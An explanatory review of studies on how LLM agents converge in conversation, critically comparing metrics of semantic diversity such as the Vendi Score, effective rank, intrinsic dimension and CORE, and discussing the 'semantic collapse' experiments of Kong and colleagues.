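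They studied grammar instead of vocabulary, using rules for building phrases, such as a noun phrase made of an article, an adjective and a noun. For rules that an agent used in the second half of a conversation, they checked whether its partner had used them in the first half, and made the same check with agents from unrelated conversations. The coefficient for being in the same conversation was 0.198. For a rule of average frequency, the odds of finding it in the first half were therefore e^0.198, or 1.22, times as high for the real partner as for an unrelated agent. In 650 telephone conversations between people, the coefficient was 0.228, or an odds ratio of 1.26.

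GPT-4o therefore adapted its grammar to its partner, about as much as people did by this measure. This is consistent with the tangram results, because an effect of this size would be hard to detect when 98% of turns already count as shared.

The comparison with unrelated conversations also controls for fading styles. Both agents may drift from their instructed styles back to the model's usual way of writing, and so become more alike without influencing each other. Agents in unrelated conversations would drift back too, which would raise the baseline as well. Kandra and colleagues also followed one pair of styles through 506 conversations and found that the agents' grammar grew steadily more similar, with the largest change near the start. That analysis had no artificial pairs, so fading styles could account for some or all of the change.

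Another control is to shuffle the turns of a conversation. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the complexity of each speaker's sentences, for example by counting layers of grammatical structure. The study tested whether the difference between speakers shrank from the first eighth of a conversation to the last eighth, then repeated the calculation at least 1,000 times with the turns in random order. Conversations between people converged more than their shuffled versions did. Conversations between people and chatbots did not converge significantly on any single measure, but a method that compared patterns across the measures found some convergence.

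Shuffling keeps the speakers, subject and words the same, so it tests whether the order of turns matters but not whether the partner does. In one of the German collections, one person explained a board game to another, and the explainer's sentences became simpler over time. The explainer may have adapted to the listener, or the complicated rules may have come first. Pairing the explainer with a listener from another session, at the same stage of the explanation, would help distinguish these possibilities.

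### Models that take over one side of a human conversation

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had models replace one speaker in about 2,700 existing conversations from the sixth turn onwards. The conversations came from film scripts, interviews on the American radio network NPR, and everyday dialogues written by learners of English. The 16 models were from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They tested every size both as a base model and after instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests.

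They compared each reply with the message just before it on four features. These were length, the use of nine classes of function words (such as articles and pronouns), shared proper nouns, and the share of words that the previous message did not contain. Similarity in length and function words follows the formula:

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a and b are the values for the two messages, so lengths of 10 and 15 words give 1 − 5/25, or 0.8. The researchers also calculated each feature for a random message from the same collection and for the human speaker's actual reply. The table gives the share of the 48 combinations of model and collection in which the model converged significantly more than the random message, and the share in which it converged significantly more than the human.

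| Feature | More than a random message | More than the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 81% | 63% |
| Function words | 92% on average scores | 10% to 56%, depending on the class |
| Proper nouns | 100% | 35% |
| Reuse of words | 85% | 79% |

Instruction-tuned models generally converged less than base models. Proper nouns were an exception, as tuned models repeated them more often than people did. Larger models were slightly closer to the human level on three of the four features, but the effect of size was not statistically significant.

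Blevins and colleagues compared each model's first reply with all five messages before it. On most features, the reply was more similar to the earlier messages of the speaker the model had replaced than to those of the other speaker. Human replies followed the same pattern. But for proper nouns, overlap with the latest message rose sharply, well above the human level. Recent turns therefore had a stronger influence mainly on the repetition of names, and much less on general style.

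A random message is a weak baseline for adaptation because it usually concerns another subject. A model may beat it on proper nouns just by staying on topic. The human reply is a better baseline because it responds to the same message, but a model's habits can still look like adaptation. For example, only 27% of the preceding messages contained a quantifier, a word such as "some" or "many", so a model that never used one would match the other 73%. The largest base version of Llama 3 underused quantifiers at similar rates whether or not the preceding message contained one. This may be why base models seemed to match their partners' use of quantifiers more closely than people did.

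### Similar answers before any contact

Models from different companies share these habits. Jiang and colleagues prompted each model separately and still found long stretches of identical wording. When they asked for a short description of a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". When they asked for a motto about success and wealth, two Qwen models both answered "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." If those two models had been in a conversation, the second motto would have looked like a copy of the first.

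For each request, Jiang and colleagues also selected the 50 most similar replies out of 1,250, which came from about 8 models on average. If every model had a distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that about 22 of the 25 models would appear if the content of a reply did not depend on which model wrote it. The models' answers therefore overlap a good deal but are far from interchangeable.

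Schaeffer and colleagues also offer some evidence on whether the subject or the model's habits do more to make replies similar. Replies to different requests had a median similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. A model's general style therefore adds almost nothing to this score when the subjects differ, although it might add something when two replies share a subject. The score also comes from embeddings, which may largely ignore stock phrases that a count of shared wording would pick up. It is also unclear how similar people's answers to the same requests would be, because the researchers suspected that language models had written most of the submissions in their small trial with human participants.

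How strongly a shared phrase suggests adaptation depends on how often it would occur anyway:

strength of evidence = P(match if partners adapt) / P(match if they do not)

Overlap that would be strong evidence of adaptation between people may be very weak evidence between models, because models may already favor the same phrases. In Brennan's studies, people in separate conversations chose the same term 10% of the time. If partners who adapt use the same term 80% of the time, a match between two people multiplies the odds that they adapted by 8. But if two models would use the same phrase 75% of the time without any contact, a match multiplies the odds by only 1.07. The 80% and 75% figures are invented for illustration.

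Using different models in a conversation does not ensure that they start with different wording. Researchers can measure their initial similarity by having each model answer the opening question alone, then track the gap in similarity between real and artificial pairs as the conversation continues. A gap that stays at zero would suggest that the conversation did not make the agents more alike. The gap cannot reveal arguments that every model omits, because they are missing from both kinds of pairs.

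## Measuring the spread of meaning with embeddings

Since word counts miss paraphrases, researchers also use embeddings to check whether a conversation's range of meanings has shrunk. They compute at least seven different quantities from these embeddings, often under the same name, "semantic diversity". One of these quantities can rise while another falls in the same transcript.

### From a transcript to a number

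To measure a transcript with embeddings, one divides it into windows of, say, ten rounds and embeds either each message or the whole text of each window. One then summarises the cosine distances between the embeddings. The meaning of the result depends on which texts one compares. Let d be the cosine distance, m₁ to mₙ the embeddings of the n messages in a window, and eₜ the embedding of the whole text of window t.

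Semantic spread is how far apart in meaning the messages within one window lie. The simplest measure of it is the mean pairwise distance:

spread = average of d(mᵢ, mⱼ) over all pairs of messages

Displacement is how far a window lies from the start of the conversation:

displacement(t) = d(eₜ, e₁)

Step-to-step distance is how far the conversation has moved since the previous window:

step(t) = d(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)

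Cross-run diversity compares separate runs with the same setup at the same point:

cross-run diversity(t) = average of d(eₜ in run a, eₜ in run b) over all pairs of runs

Kong and colleagues use all of these except the mean pairwise distance. They call displacement "within-run semantic diversity", which is easy to misread because displacement does not measure how varied the messages in a window are.

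### Displacement is not spread

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, so that each message was an arrow on a flat page. Two conversations about the car-free city centre open with the same three messages about air pollution, whose arrows point at 0, 5 and 10 degrees. In one conversation, the agents later exchange nearly identical thanks for a pleasant discussion. In the other, they keep discussing the car-free centre, but one message is now about shops, one about the air and one about ambulances.

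| | Ends in thanks | Stays with the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in the first window | 0°, 5°, 10° | 0°, 5°, 10° |
| Directions in a later window | 60°, 65°, 70° | −35°, 5°, 45° |
| Displacement | 0.50 | 0 |
| Spread in the first window | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Spread in the later window | 0.008 | 0.43 |

The displacement here compares the average directions of the two windows. The conversation that ends in thanks has moved far but is as narrow as it was at the start. The conversation that stays with the closure has an average direction of 5 degrees throughout, although its messages are now much more spread out. Ranking the two conversations' spread by displacement alone would therefore put them in the wrong order. The research discussions that Chen and colleagues studied were like the second conversation, with ideas that spread out around a centre that moved less and less.

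Displacement can also stop rising while a conversation keeps changing its subject. If three windows are about air quality, football and opera, and their embeddings are at right angles to each other, the displacements are 0, 1 and 1. The move to opera doesn't change the displacement because opera is as far from air quality as football is. The step-to-step distance for this move is 1, but it would also be 1 if the third window went back to air quality, so it doesn't distinguish a new subject from a return to an old one. The smallest distance between a window and any earlier window would distinguish them, because it is 1 for opera and 0 for the return.

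Cross-run diversity can be high even when every run is repetitive, for example when ten runs each repeat a different sentence. Kong and colleagues saw something similar after training a model to produce more diverse output. The distance between runs grew because each run degenerated into different nonsense.

### An effective number of texts

Mean pairwise distance can also fail to reveal repetition. If four messages consist of two unrelated statements, each made twice, four of the six pairs are at distance 1 and two are at distance 0, so the mean is 0.67. Four messages that all lie 0.67 apart have the same mean, although none repeats another.

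The Vendi Score separates these cases. It is an effective number of distinct items, computed from all pairwise similarities in a set. For n texts, one writes the cosine similarities into a table K with n rows and n columns, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ of the resulting table show how the texts' content is distributed over independent directions. They add up to 1, so one can take their entropy as if they were shares:

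Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The score is n when the texts have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. It is 2 for the two statements made twice each and 3.46 for the four different messages.

Effective rank has a similar formula but a different input. One stacks the embeddings as the rows of a table E, computes its singular values σ, and divides each by their sum:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p), with p = σ / Σσ

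If every embedding has length 1, the singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of K. Taking square roots raises small values relative to large ones, so effective rank is higher than the Vendi Score unless all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. In the example of two statements each made twice, they are equal, and both measures give 2.

If three texts each have a cosine similarity of 0.888 to the other two, their similarity matrix K has one eigenvalue of 1 + 2 × 0.888 = 2.776 and two eigenvalues of 1 − 0.888 = 0.112.

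| Step | Vendi Score | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Values used | 2.776, 0.112, 0.112 | Their roots: 1.666, 0.335, 0.335 |
| Shares | 0.925, 0.037, 0.037 | 0.713, 0.143, 0.143 |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.317 | 0.798 |
| Result, out of 3 | 1.37 | 2.22 |

The three texts have a Vendi Score of little more than one but an effective rank of more than two, and both calculations are correct. Even at a similarity of 0.99, the effective rank is still 1.50, while the Vendi Score is 1.05.

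### A committee of three

In *Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (Patel, 2026), three copies of Qwen2.5-14B, a model from Alibaba, answered 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. One copy acted as a methodical solver, one as a sceptical verifier and one as a concise expert. Each wrote up to 128 tokens of reasoning before it received anything from the others. The mean similarity between their reasoning was 0.888, and the effective rank was 2.17 out of 3.

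Patel uses singular values, so the figure to compare with 2.17 is 2.22, not 1.37. A small shortfall is expected when averaging over 100 questions, because similarity varies between them and an increase in similarity lowers effective rank more than an equal decrease raises it.

Patel concludes from these numbers that such a committee has the effective diversity of about two independent chains of reasoning. The Vendi Score would give fewer than one and a half for the same similarity. This estimate therefore depends on whether one takes a square root, and only the claim that the three texts are much alike holds under both definitions.

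It is also unclear how much of this similarity the committee could have avoided, because all three texts answer the same question and repeat its numbers and objects, and Patel doesn't report the similarity for copies that worked without roles. The similarity was also measured before the agents exchanged any messages, so conversation did not cause it. On a harder set of problems, the similarity rose to between 0.904 and 0.907 and the effective rank fell to 2.09. Patel attributes this to the model having fewer confident alternatives on hard problems. But 128 tokens may cover only the opening of a hard solution, where the agents restate the problem, and those restatements would be similar even if the rest of the solutions differed.

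Patel then used the embeddings to weight the agents' votes, giving more weight to agents whose reasoning was less like the others'. One version first rotated the embeddings to make them perpendicular to each other. This brought the similarity to 0 and the effective rank to 3.00, the highest possible value, while the text of the reasoning stayed the same. The rotated version answered 83% of the questions correctly and the unrotated one 87%. When the experiment was repeated, they answered 84% and 85% correctly. The accuracy of individual methods shifted by one to three points between the two runs, so there is no sign that a perfect diversity score helped.

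### Models that label texts together

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which a set of points varies. Points scattered along a curved wire have an intrinsic dimension of about 1, even in a space with hundreds of axes. The TwoNN method (for "two nearest neighbours") estimates it by finding the distance r₁ from each text to its nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to the next nearest. If the points are evenly dense locally, the share of texts whose ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds a given value is μ^(−D), where D is the dimension. On a line, half of the points have a second neighbour at least twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, only about one in a thousand does. A simple estimate from N texts is:

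D = N / Σ ln μ

This formula uses only the ratio of distances. If all the texts moved ten times closer together, D would stay the same, so intrinsic dimension does not measure spread either.

In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) used embeddings to measure the spread of meaning in a task from social research, in which people read a text and give it a short label, or code, that names its theme. They chose 500 online comments of at least 100 words whose toxicity human raters had strongly disagreed about. Groups of two, three or five different models labelled each comment. Each model first proposed a code alone, then revised it over one to five rounds while reading one-sentence summaries of all earlier turns, and finally wrote a concluding code. Running every comment with all three group sizes and all five discussion lengths produced 7,500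 discussions and about 125,000 messages.

The models' codes shared more words as a discussion went on, and ROUGE-L rose most at the last step. At that step, each model is instructed to conclude from the shared history, which may account for some of the gain. Longer discussions did not always end in more overlap. The table gives the average ROUGE-L between the models' final codes for three of the settings.

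| Instruction and group | 1 round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal definition of a code, 2 models | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Formal definition of a code, 3 models | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| "From the perspective of a social scientist", 5 models | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

The wording of the instruction made more difference than the number of rounds. Parfenova and colleagues pooled the codes of all models at each stage to estimate intrinsic dimension.

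| Group | Before discussion | Final codes | Largest single drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 models | 13.55 | 13.11 | 1.72, at the last step |
| 3 models | 7.94 | 0.64 | 4.63, in the first round |
| 5 models | 7.66 | 0.42 | 3.75, in the first round |

Average cosine similarity, by contrast, rose only slightly. Parfenova and colleagues interpret cosine similarity as alignment in wording and the drop in dimension as a deeper compression of meaning. But both measures describe how the outputs lie relative to each other, and their formulas give no reason to link one to wording and the other to meaning.

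The final values of 0.64 and 0.42 are also too low for a smooth space of themes, which would have at least one dimension, but near-copies could produce them. If every code has one near-copy at a distance of 0.01 and its next neighbour at 0.5, the ratio of the two distances is 50 and the estimate is 1/ln 50, or 0.26. Such near-copies would appear whenever models settled on almost the same label for each comment, even if the labels for different comments stayed as varied as before. The drop would then reflect agreement about each comment and would be little evidence of how the range of themes across the 500 had changed.

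That explanation does not account for the groups of two, whose codes also overlapped heavily but whose dimension barely changed. The outcome may depend on how the program handles exact copies, for which r₁ is zero and the ratio is undefined. Besides size, the groups differed in their models. The pair consisted of two Llama models, while the larger groups included DeepSeek-R1, whose written-out reasoning Parfenova and colleagues left in its outputs.

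Two discussions from the study show why someone has to read the codes to interpret an overlap score. In one, five models began with codes such as "Criticizing Enabling Culture", "Misguided Compassion" and "Compassion Fatigue & Blaming Policy". All five ended with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique", which drops the charge of enabling, and ROUGE-L rose by 0.61. In the other, the models began with codes that were already close in meaning and settled on "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media", and ROUGE-L rose by 0.45. Parfenova and colleagues judge that the first group lost nuance and the second gained clarity, although ROUGE-L rose in both.

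### Three measures in one score

Some researchers combine several measures so that they can rank conversations with one number. In *CORE*, Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026) multiply three factors, each between 0 and 1:

CORE = H / log K × (1 − R)^α × (1 − S)^β

H is the entropy of the distribution over clusters of similar content, and K is the largest number of clusters allowed. R is the share of word sequences that occur more than once, and S is the average cosine similarity between one message and the next. The exponents α and β come from the conversations. α describes how steeply word frequency falls from the most common word to rarer ones, and β is the exponent of Heaps' law.

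The study paired eight open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in all 64 ordered combinations. Each pair held 30 dialogues of ten turns from each of three opening prompts, for 5,760 dialogues in total.

| Prompt | Mean CORE | Standard deviation | Mean α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a puzzle together | 0.163 | 0.158 | 2.03 |
| Outwit an opponent in a negotiation | 0.155 | 0.157 | 1.97 |
| Casual conversation without an agenda | 0.247 | 0.188 | 1.90 |

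Pandey and colleagues attribute the differences to the agents' incentives. But the casual prompt also leaves the subject open, while the other two name one, so casual dialogues could score higher merely because they can change subject more freely.

Because the score is a product, very different conversations can receive the same value. With α = 2 and β = 0.6, a dialogue that covers many clusters (0.9 on the entropy factor) but repeats half of its word sequences, with S at 0.2, scores 0.20. So does one that covers few clusters (0.3) and repeats only a tenth, with S at 0.3. The score therefore can't distinguish varied content in repetitive language from limited content in varied language, which is necessary to tell a change of style from a loss of ideas. Pandey and colleagues report only the combined score, so readers can't recover the factors.

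The fitted exponent α also makes dialogues harder to compare, because it depends on the other dialogues in the collection. Across pairs and prompts, α ranged from 1.43 to 2.41. If half of the word sequences are repeats, the repetition factor is 0.37 with the lowest α and 0.19 with the highest, so this factor can differ twofold between two dialogues with equal repetition.

A negotiation in which both agents kept repeating "I have a great deal for you" correctly scored very low, at 0.004. The highest score, 0.866, went to a casual chat about novels. After the agents had said goodbye, one suddenly produced an instruction to write a short story about time travel, and the rest of the dialogue was that story. The break probably raised the score by adding new clusters and words, even though the dialogue had failed as a conversation.

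### Embedding model, message length and window size

Every figure in this section also depends on the model that produces the embeddings. When Patel replaced the embedding model nomic-embed-text with mxbai-embed-large, the mean similarity rose from 0.888 to 0.908 and the effective rank fell from 2.17 to 2.09. The mean distance fell by 18%, from 0.112 to 0.092. Some of the change may come from the questions, because the nomic-embed-text figures cover 100 questions and the mxbai-embed-large figures cover 50. Embedding the same texts with both models would isolate the effect of the embedding model, and would take little compute compared with generating the texts.

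Message length also matters, because longer messages tend to cover more points. Kong and colleagues compared the first message with each later one in 2,000 Reddit discussions and in conversations by four models. Pooled over messages 2 to 92, the models' messages were closer to the opening message than the Reddit messages were, by 0.327. Adjusting statistically for message length reduced this difference to between 0.209 and 0.250, depending on the form of the adjustment, so length accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the apparent gap.

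The same comparison shows why one should look at change as well as level.

| Mean distance from the first message | Message 2 | Message 92 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.690 | 0.748 | +0.058 |
| Models | 0.283 | 0.458 | +0.175 |

The models stayed closer to their opening message than the Reddit users did throughout, but from the second message on they moved further, and the gap narrowed from 0.41 to 0.29. This comparison gives no reason to think that longer conversations widened the gap between models and people. The Reddit comments come from different people replying to one post, so the second comment is already unlike the first. Their large distances reflect differences among commenters at least as much as any movement of the discussion.

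Combining many messages into one vector shrinks distances in a predictable way. If any two messages have a cosine similarity of s, the averages of two windows with k messages each have a similarity of:

ks / (1 + (k − 1)s)

With s = 0.5, the distance is 0.5 between single messages, 0.09 between averages of ten messages, and 0.03 between averages of thirty. Averaging cancels out the differences between messages and keeps what they share. Kong and colleagues embed the text of ten rounds at once. If it is longer than 25,000 characters, they cut it into pieces of that length and average the pieces' embeddings. The embedding of a long text also represents all its messages with one list of numbers, though it is not exactly their average. The displacement of 0.192 that Kong and colleagues report late in the long runs is therefore not comparable with a distance between two messages.

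Averaging also hides spread. A window in which half the messages are about shops and half are about the air can have the same average as one in which every message mentions both. Detecting the difference requires embedding each message separately, as Kong and colleagues do for the Vendi Score.

The Vendi Score also depends on the number of texts. It cannot exceed that number, so researchers often divide by it, but the result still depends on how many texts there are. If every pair of texts has a similarity of 0.5, the normalised score is 0.79 for three texts, 0.53 for ten and 0.34 for thirty. A conversation would therefore appear to narrow just because its agents switched to shorter and more frequent messages. In a comparison with human discussions, Kong and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting each stretch of 2,000 tokens into twenty pieces of 100 tokens, so that every score is computed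 from the same number of texts of the same length.

### Flat plots and the number of runs

Many studies illustrate narrowing by plotting each text as a dot on a plane. A plane cannot preserve all the distances between embeddings. Three texts that are equally far apart can be drawn as the corners of a triangle, but there is no correct place for a fourth text at the same distance from all three, so any plot has to draw some pairs too close or too far apart. UMAP, the method that Kong and colleagues and Parfenova and colleagues use, is designed mainly to keep neighbouring texts together. Its axes have no fixed direction or scale, and a cluster that looks tight on the plot may be spread out in the original space. A plot may suggest where to look for narrowing, but the evidence has to come from distances between the full embeddings.

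Pandey and colleagues use a related method, t-SNE, to plot dialogues under the three prompts, which form separate clusters. The plot is based on weighted word counts, not embeddings. Dialogues about puzzles would separate from dialogues about prices on such a plot because they use different words, even if the incentives had no effect on the range of meaning.

Measuring cross-run diversity takes more runs than most experiments have. Kong and colleagues tested this with six runs of 200 rounds for each of five models. They estimated the standard error by leaving out one run at a time and measuring how much the results varied.

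| Runs | Pairs of runs | Mean standard error | Phi-4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.046 | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.027 |

Doubling the number of independent observations normally divides the standard error by 1.4, which would give 0.047, but here the error halved. With three runs, one unusual run has a large influence, because each run is in two of the three pairs and removing it leaves a single pair. Much of the improvement came from Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, while the error for Claude Sonnet 5 fell only slightly.

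With a standard error of 0.066, a 95% interval extends about 0.13 in each direction. Most conditions that Kong and colleagues compare have three runs per model, so a moderate effect on a single model's cross-run diversity could go unnoticed.

Measuring more windows does not make up for missing runs. The error bars in several of their charts treat the 60 windows from three runs as 60 independent observations. If all the windows in a run carried the same information, those bars should be more than four times as long. Their significance tests group windows by run, or by pair of runs for cross-run diversity, so they are the safer guide to whether two conditions differ.

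## Conversations whose vocabulary grows while their meaning stays in place

In the 1,000-round conversations run by Kong and colleagues, the agents kept introducing new words long after the meaning of the conversations had stopped moving away from its starting point. The researchers call this semantic collapse and tried thirteen kinds of changes to prevent it. Their measurements provide fairly good evidence that the agents settled on a small range of subjects. They provide little evidence about arguments, because the agents had no question to argue about.

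### Three agents in an infinite space

Each run had three copies of one model. The prompt gave each agent a name, listed the other two, and included the line "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules." Each agent could take any action it wanted, alone or with others.

In every round, the agents acted in random order. A referee model judged whether each message was addressed to other agents. If it was, both other agents received it and sent their reactions back to the sender. Agents could also invite each other into a group channel. Each agent had access to the most recent rounds and to older messages that a search program retrieved from its memory. Messages could be up to 200 tokens long, and the temperature was 0.9.

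The long runs used GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4, and an older OpenAI model labeled GPT-4-mini in the study. Each model had three runs, and the 15 runs produced about 104,000 messages, or 69 per ten-round window.

To see what the agents wrote about, the researchers grouped each model's windows by their embeddings and looked for the words that distinguished the groups. Phi-4's windows fell into two groups, one with typical words such as "clarity", "context" and "guidance", and the other with "feedback", "engagement" and "improvement". Both sound like office talk about working together, but without a task to work on. Across the five models, the centres of such groups were only 0.162 apart in cosine distance. A run usually stayed in one group for a long time, and runs did not move through the groups in a common order.

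### What rose and what fell

Displacement, the distance of each window from the first, rose early and then levelled off. It averaged 0.192 over the last 500 rounds, and its remaining upward trend of 0.0011 per 100 rounds was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Since displacement doesn't measure how varied a window is, Kong and colleagues added two other measures. For the first, they cut the text into fragments of 16 tokens, drew ten at random from one third of a run, and divided the fragments' Vendi Score by ten. They averaged the result over 200 draws. The second measure uses latent Dirichlet allocation instead of embeddings. This method infers topics from which words tend to occur in the same texts, then estimates each topic's share of a window. The entropy of these shares gives an effective number of topics.

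| Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 0 by definition | 0.192 |
| Normalised Vendi Score, first and last third | 0.716 | 0.696 |
| Effective number of topics, first and last 100 rounds | 2.38 | 1.65 |
| Estimated share of the leading topic | 71% | 84% |
| Change in topic shares from one window to the next | 0.165 | 0.103 |

The Vendi Score falls only slightly. Ten random fragments were as varied as 7.16 unrelated ones in the first third and 6.96 in the last. The drop of 0.020 has a 95% interval of 0.003 to 0.038. Comparing thirds would understate the narrowing if most of it happened in the opening rounds, because the first third includes hundreds of later rounds. The fragments are also only sixteen tokens long, about a dozen words, which is seldom enough to state a reason and its conclusion.

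The 31% fall in the topic measure is the study's best evidence of narrowing. It appeared in all 60 combinations of number of topics and random starting point that the researchers tried, and it remained after they adjusted for the amount of text. One weakness is that they inferred the topics from all windows together. If a run settles into a fixed vocabulary by round 200, four fifths of its windows contain that vocabulary, and the method is likely to give that vocabulary its own topic. The opening windows may then look like mixtures of several topics even if they cover no more subjects than later ones. Inferring the topics from equal numbers of early and late windows would reduce this problem.

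A displacement of 0.192 should be compared with how far apart two windows would be if nothing had changed. Because averaging shrinks distances, two windows of 69 messages each would be only about 0.01 apart if any two messages had a similarity of 0.5. This rough estimate suggests that the conversations did move away from their opening before they settled.

The five models' conversations remained distinct from one another. The researchers trained a classifier on short runs to tell the models apart, then applied it to the long runs. It identified the right model in 93% of the first 200 rounds and 99% of the last 200. In a separate comparison of four models, all four shifted from statements towards questions. Three became warmer in tone, while GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, became more detached.

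### The comparison with Reddit

Kong and colleagues chose their 2,000 Reddit threads at random from about 192,000 discussions in the first five months of 2026, each with at least 50 comments. The models' conversations stayed closer to their first message than the threads did to theirs, even after adjusting for message length.

In that comparison, only the people had a question to answer. The researchers therefore gave groups of three agents six questions from the forum AskReddit, using four models. They compared the first 20,000 tokens of each conversation with the first 20,000 tokens of the human comments.

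| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the first 200 tokens | 0.507 | 0.367 |
| Distance between 100-token pieces within 2,000 tokens | 0.653 | 0.377 |
| Normalised Vendi Score of 20 such pieces | 0.562 | 0.249 |
| Change in that score from the first 6,000 tokens to the last 6,000 | +0.025 | −0.015 |

Twenty pieces of human discussion had as much variety as about 11 unrelated pieces, compared with 5 for the models. The models' score fell by only 0.015 during the conversation, a twentieth of the 0.313 gap between them and the humans, so most of the gap was there from the start. This fits what Jiang and colleagues found, that models give similar answers to open questions before they have had any contact with each other.

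Unlike a conversation between three agents, a Reddit thread has dozens of contributors, many of whom comment once and leave. AskReddit questions also tend to invite personal stories, and people have different lives to draw on. Three copies of one model have the same training, and in these runs they have no biographies.

When the researchers adjusted for the number of contributors, the gap in distance from the start fell from 0.140 to 0.126, and the gap in the Vendi Score fell from 0.313 to 0.225. The adjustment can't do much because the agents always came in threes while the human discussions had more contributors, so the statistical model has to estimate how three people would have scored. Recording three people discussing the same question at length would be a fairer test and would probably show a smaller gap.

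### Thirteen kinds of changes

For each change, Kong and colleagues compared the new runs with standard ones, usually over 200 rounds with three runs per model. Each comparison covers one model in one changed setting. The table counts the comparisons in which displacement or cross-run diversity changed significantly, after correction for the number of tests.

| What changed | Displacement | Cross-run diversity |
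|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from 0 to 2 | Lower in 1 of 16 | Lower in 4 of 16 |
| Message limit of 1,500 tokens instead of 200 | No clear change | Lower in 3 of 4 |
| Other prompts | Lower in 3 of 22 | Lower in 11 of 22 |
| No long-term memory | Lower on average | Lower |
| More varied choice of memories | No clear change | Lower in 2 of 4 |
| One, five or ten agents | No clear change | Lower in 5 of 11 |
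| Two other programs for running agents | No clear change | Lower in 3 of 8 |
| Unrelated text added every 30 rounds | No clear change | No clear change |
| Three different models | No clear change | Lower |
| Two "uncensored" models | No clear change | Lower in 1 of 2 |
| Less sycophancy | No clear change | No clear change |
| Penalty for resembling recent messages | No clear change | Lower |
| Training for diversity | Higher, from an early jump | Higher |

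Only training for diversity raised either measure significantly. The other changes may still have had effects, because three runs can be too few to detect even a large one. For example, in AutoGen, one of the two other programs for running agents, Phi-4's displacement was 0.20 higher than in the standard setup. This difference was as large as the average late displacement in the long runs, but it wasn't significant. None of these experiments used GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models in the long runs, so it is unknown whether those models would have responded differently.

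Some of the falls in semantic diversity may come from the way it is measured. Agents that can write 1,500 tokens at a time put more text into each ten-round window, and so do groups of five or ten agents. Windows with more text tend to have more similar embeddings, even if the agents raise just as many subjects. Comparing equal amounts of text would show whether any of the decline remains.

In Kong and colleagues' experiments, removing long-term memory made GPT-4-mini's runs more alike, by 0.178. Chu and colleagues found instead that their simulated villagers' conversations varied more without memories. The results probably differ because of where the memories came from. The villagers' restarted conversations all began with the same memories, which made them more alike. In Kong and colleagues' runs, each group built up its own memories, so removing them removed a source of variation between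 runs.

### Prompts that asked for variety

One alternative prompt told the agents to treat their memory as a blacklist and to change at least three things in each message, such as the subject, setting or format. Another placed them in a workspace with whiteboards. Others gave them contrasting personalities, or the biographies of the scholars Herbert Simon, Judea Pearl and Deborah Mayo. A structured version asked for research ideas and gave the agents the roles of explorer, critic and "branch keeper", who was to stop the group from merging its ideas.

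The structured prompt lowered cross-run diversity in all four models, and in three of them the drop was significant, at about 0.2. But it also gave every run the same task, brainstorming about AI research, and runs that share a task should resemble each other more than runs without one. This resemblance doesn't show that the agents had fewer ideas, and someone would have to count the ideas to find out.

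The history prompt is even harder to interpret. It told the agents to pick a new pre-1900 subject for every message, in a different century, region or field. Displacement did not change significantly in any of the four models. If the agents obeyed, each window contained dozens of short essays on unrelated subjects, all in the same four-part format. The average would then differ little from one window to the next, so displacement would stay low however many subjects the agents covered. It would also stay low if they disobeyed and repeated themselves. Displacement can't distinguish these cases, but a person reading the transcripts could do so within minutes.

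### More randomness

A higher temperature makes a model more likely to pick improbable words. At a temperature of 2, the agents' vocabulary was 21 to 36 times as large as usual, but most of the semantic scores fell. Cross-run diversity dropped by 0.246 for GPT-4-mini and 0.340 for Phi-4, and Phi-4's displacement dropped by 0.145. The corresponding changes for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna were smaller and not significant.

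The transcripts show why the vocabulary grew. One message by DeepSeek-V3 described a "voice a helix of quiet static breathing glyphs", and Phi-4 produced strings of word fragments, brand names and computer code. Almost every such fragment counts as a new word, so a growing vocabulary is a sign of new content only if the text also makes sense.

Kong and colleagues suggest that agents can't develop a line of thought once the conversation has become incoherent. Averaging over long texts may also contribute. If every run draws its fragments from the whole vocabulary, any two long stretches are similar mixtures, and their embeddings may be close together.

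Separate runs differed even at a temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. Each run gave its agents new names and identifiers, and these small differences were enough to make the conversations diverge.

### Other models and less flattery

In the mixed runs, GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 talked to each other. Their displacement was 0.011 lower than in the standard runs, which is not a clear change. On another estimate of late diversity, the mixed group scored 0.249, while groups of only one model scored 0.219 (DeepSeek-V3), 0.346 (GPT-4-mini) and 0.405 (Phi-4). The mixed group was therefore less diverse than the GPT-4-mini and Phi-4 groups, so combining models did not add their ranges together.

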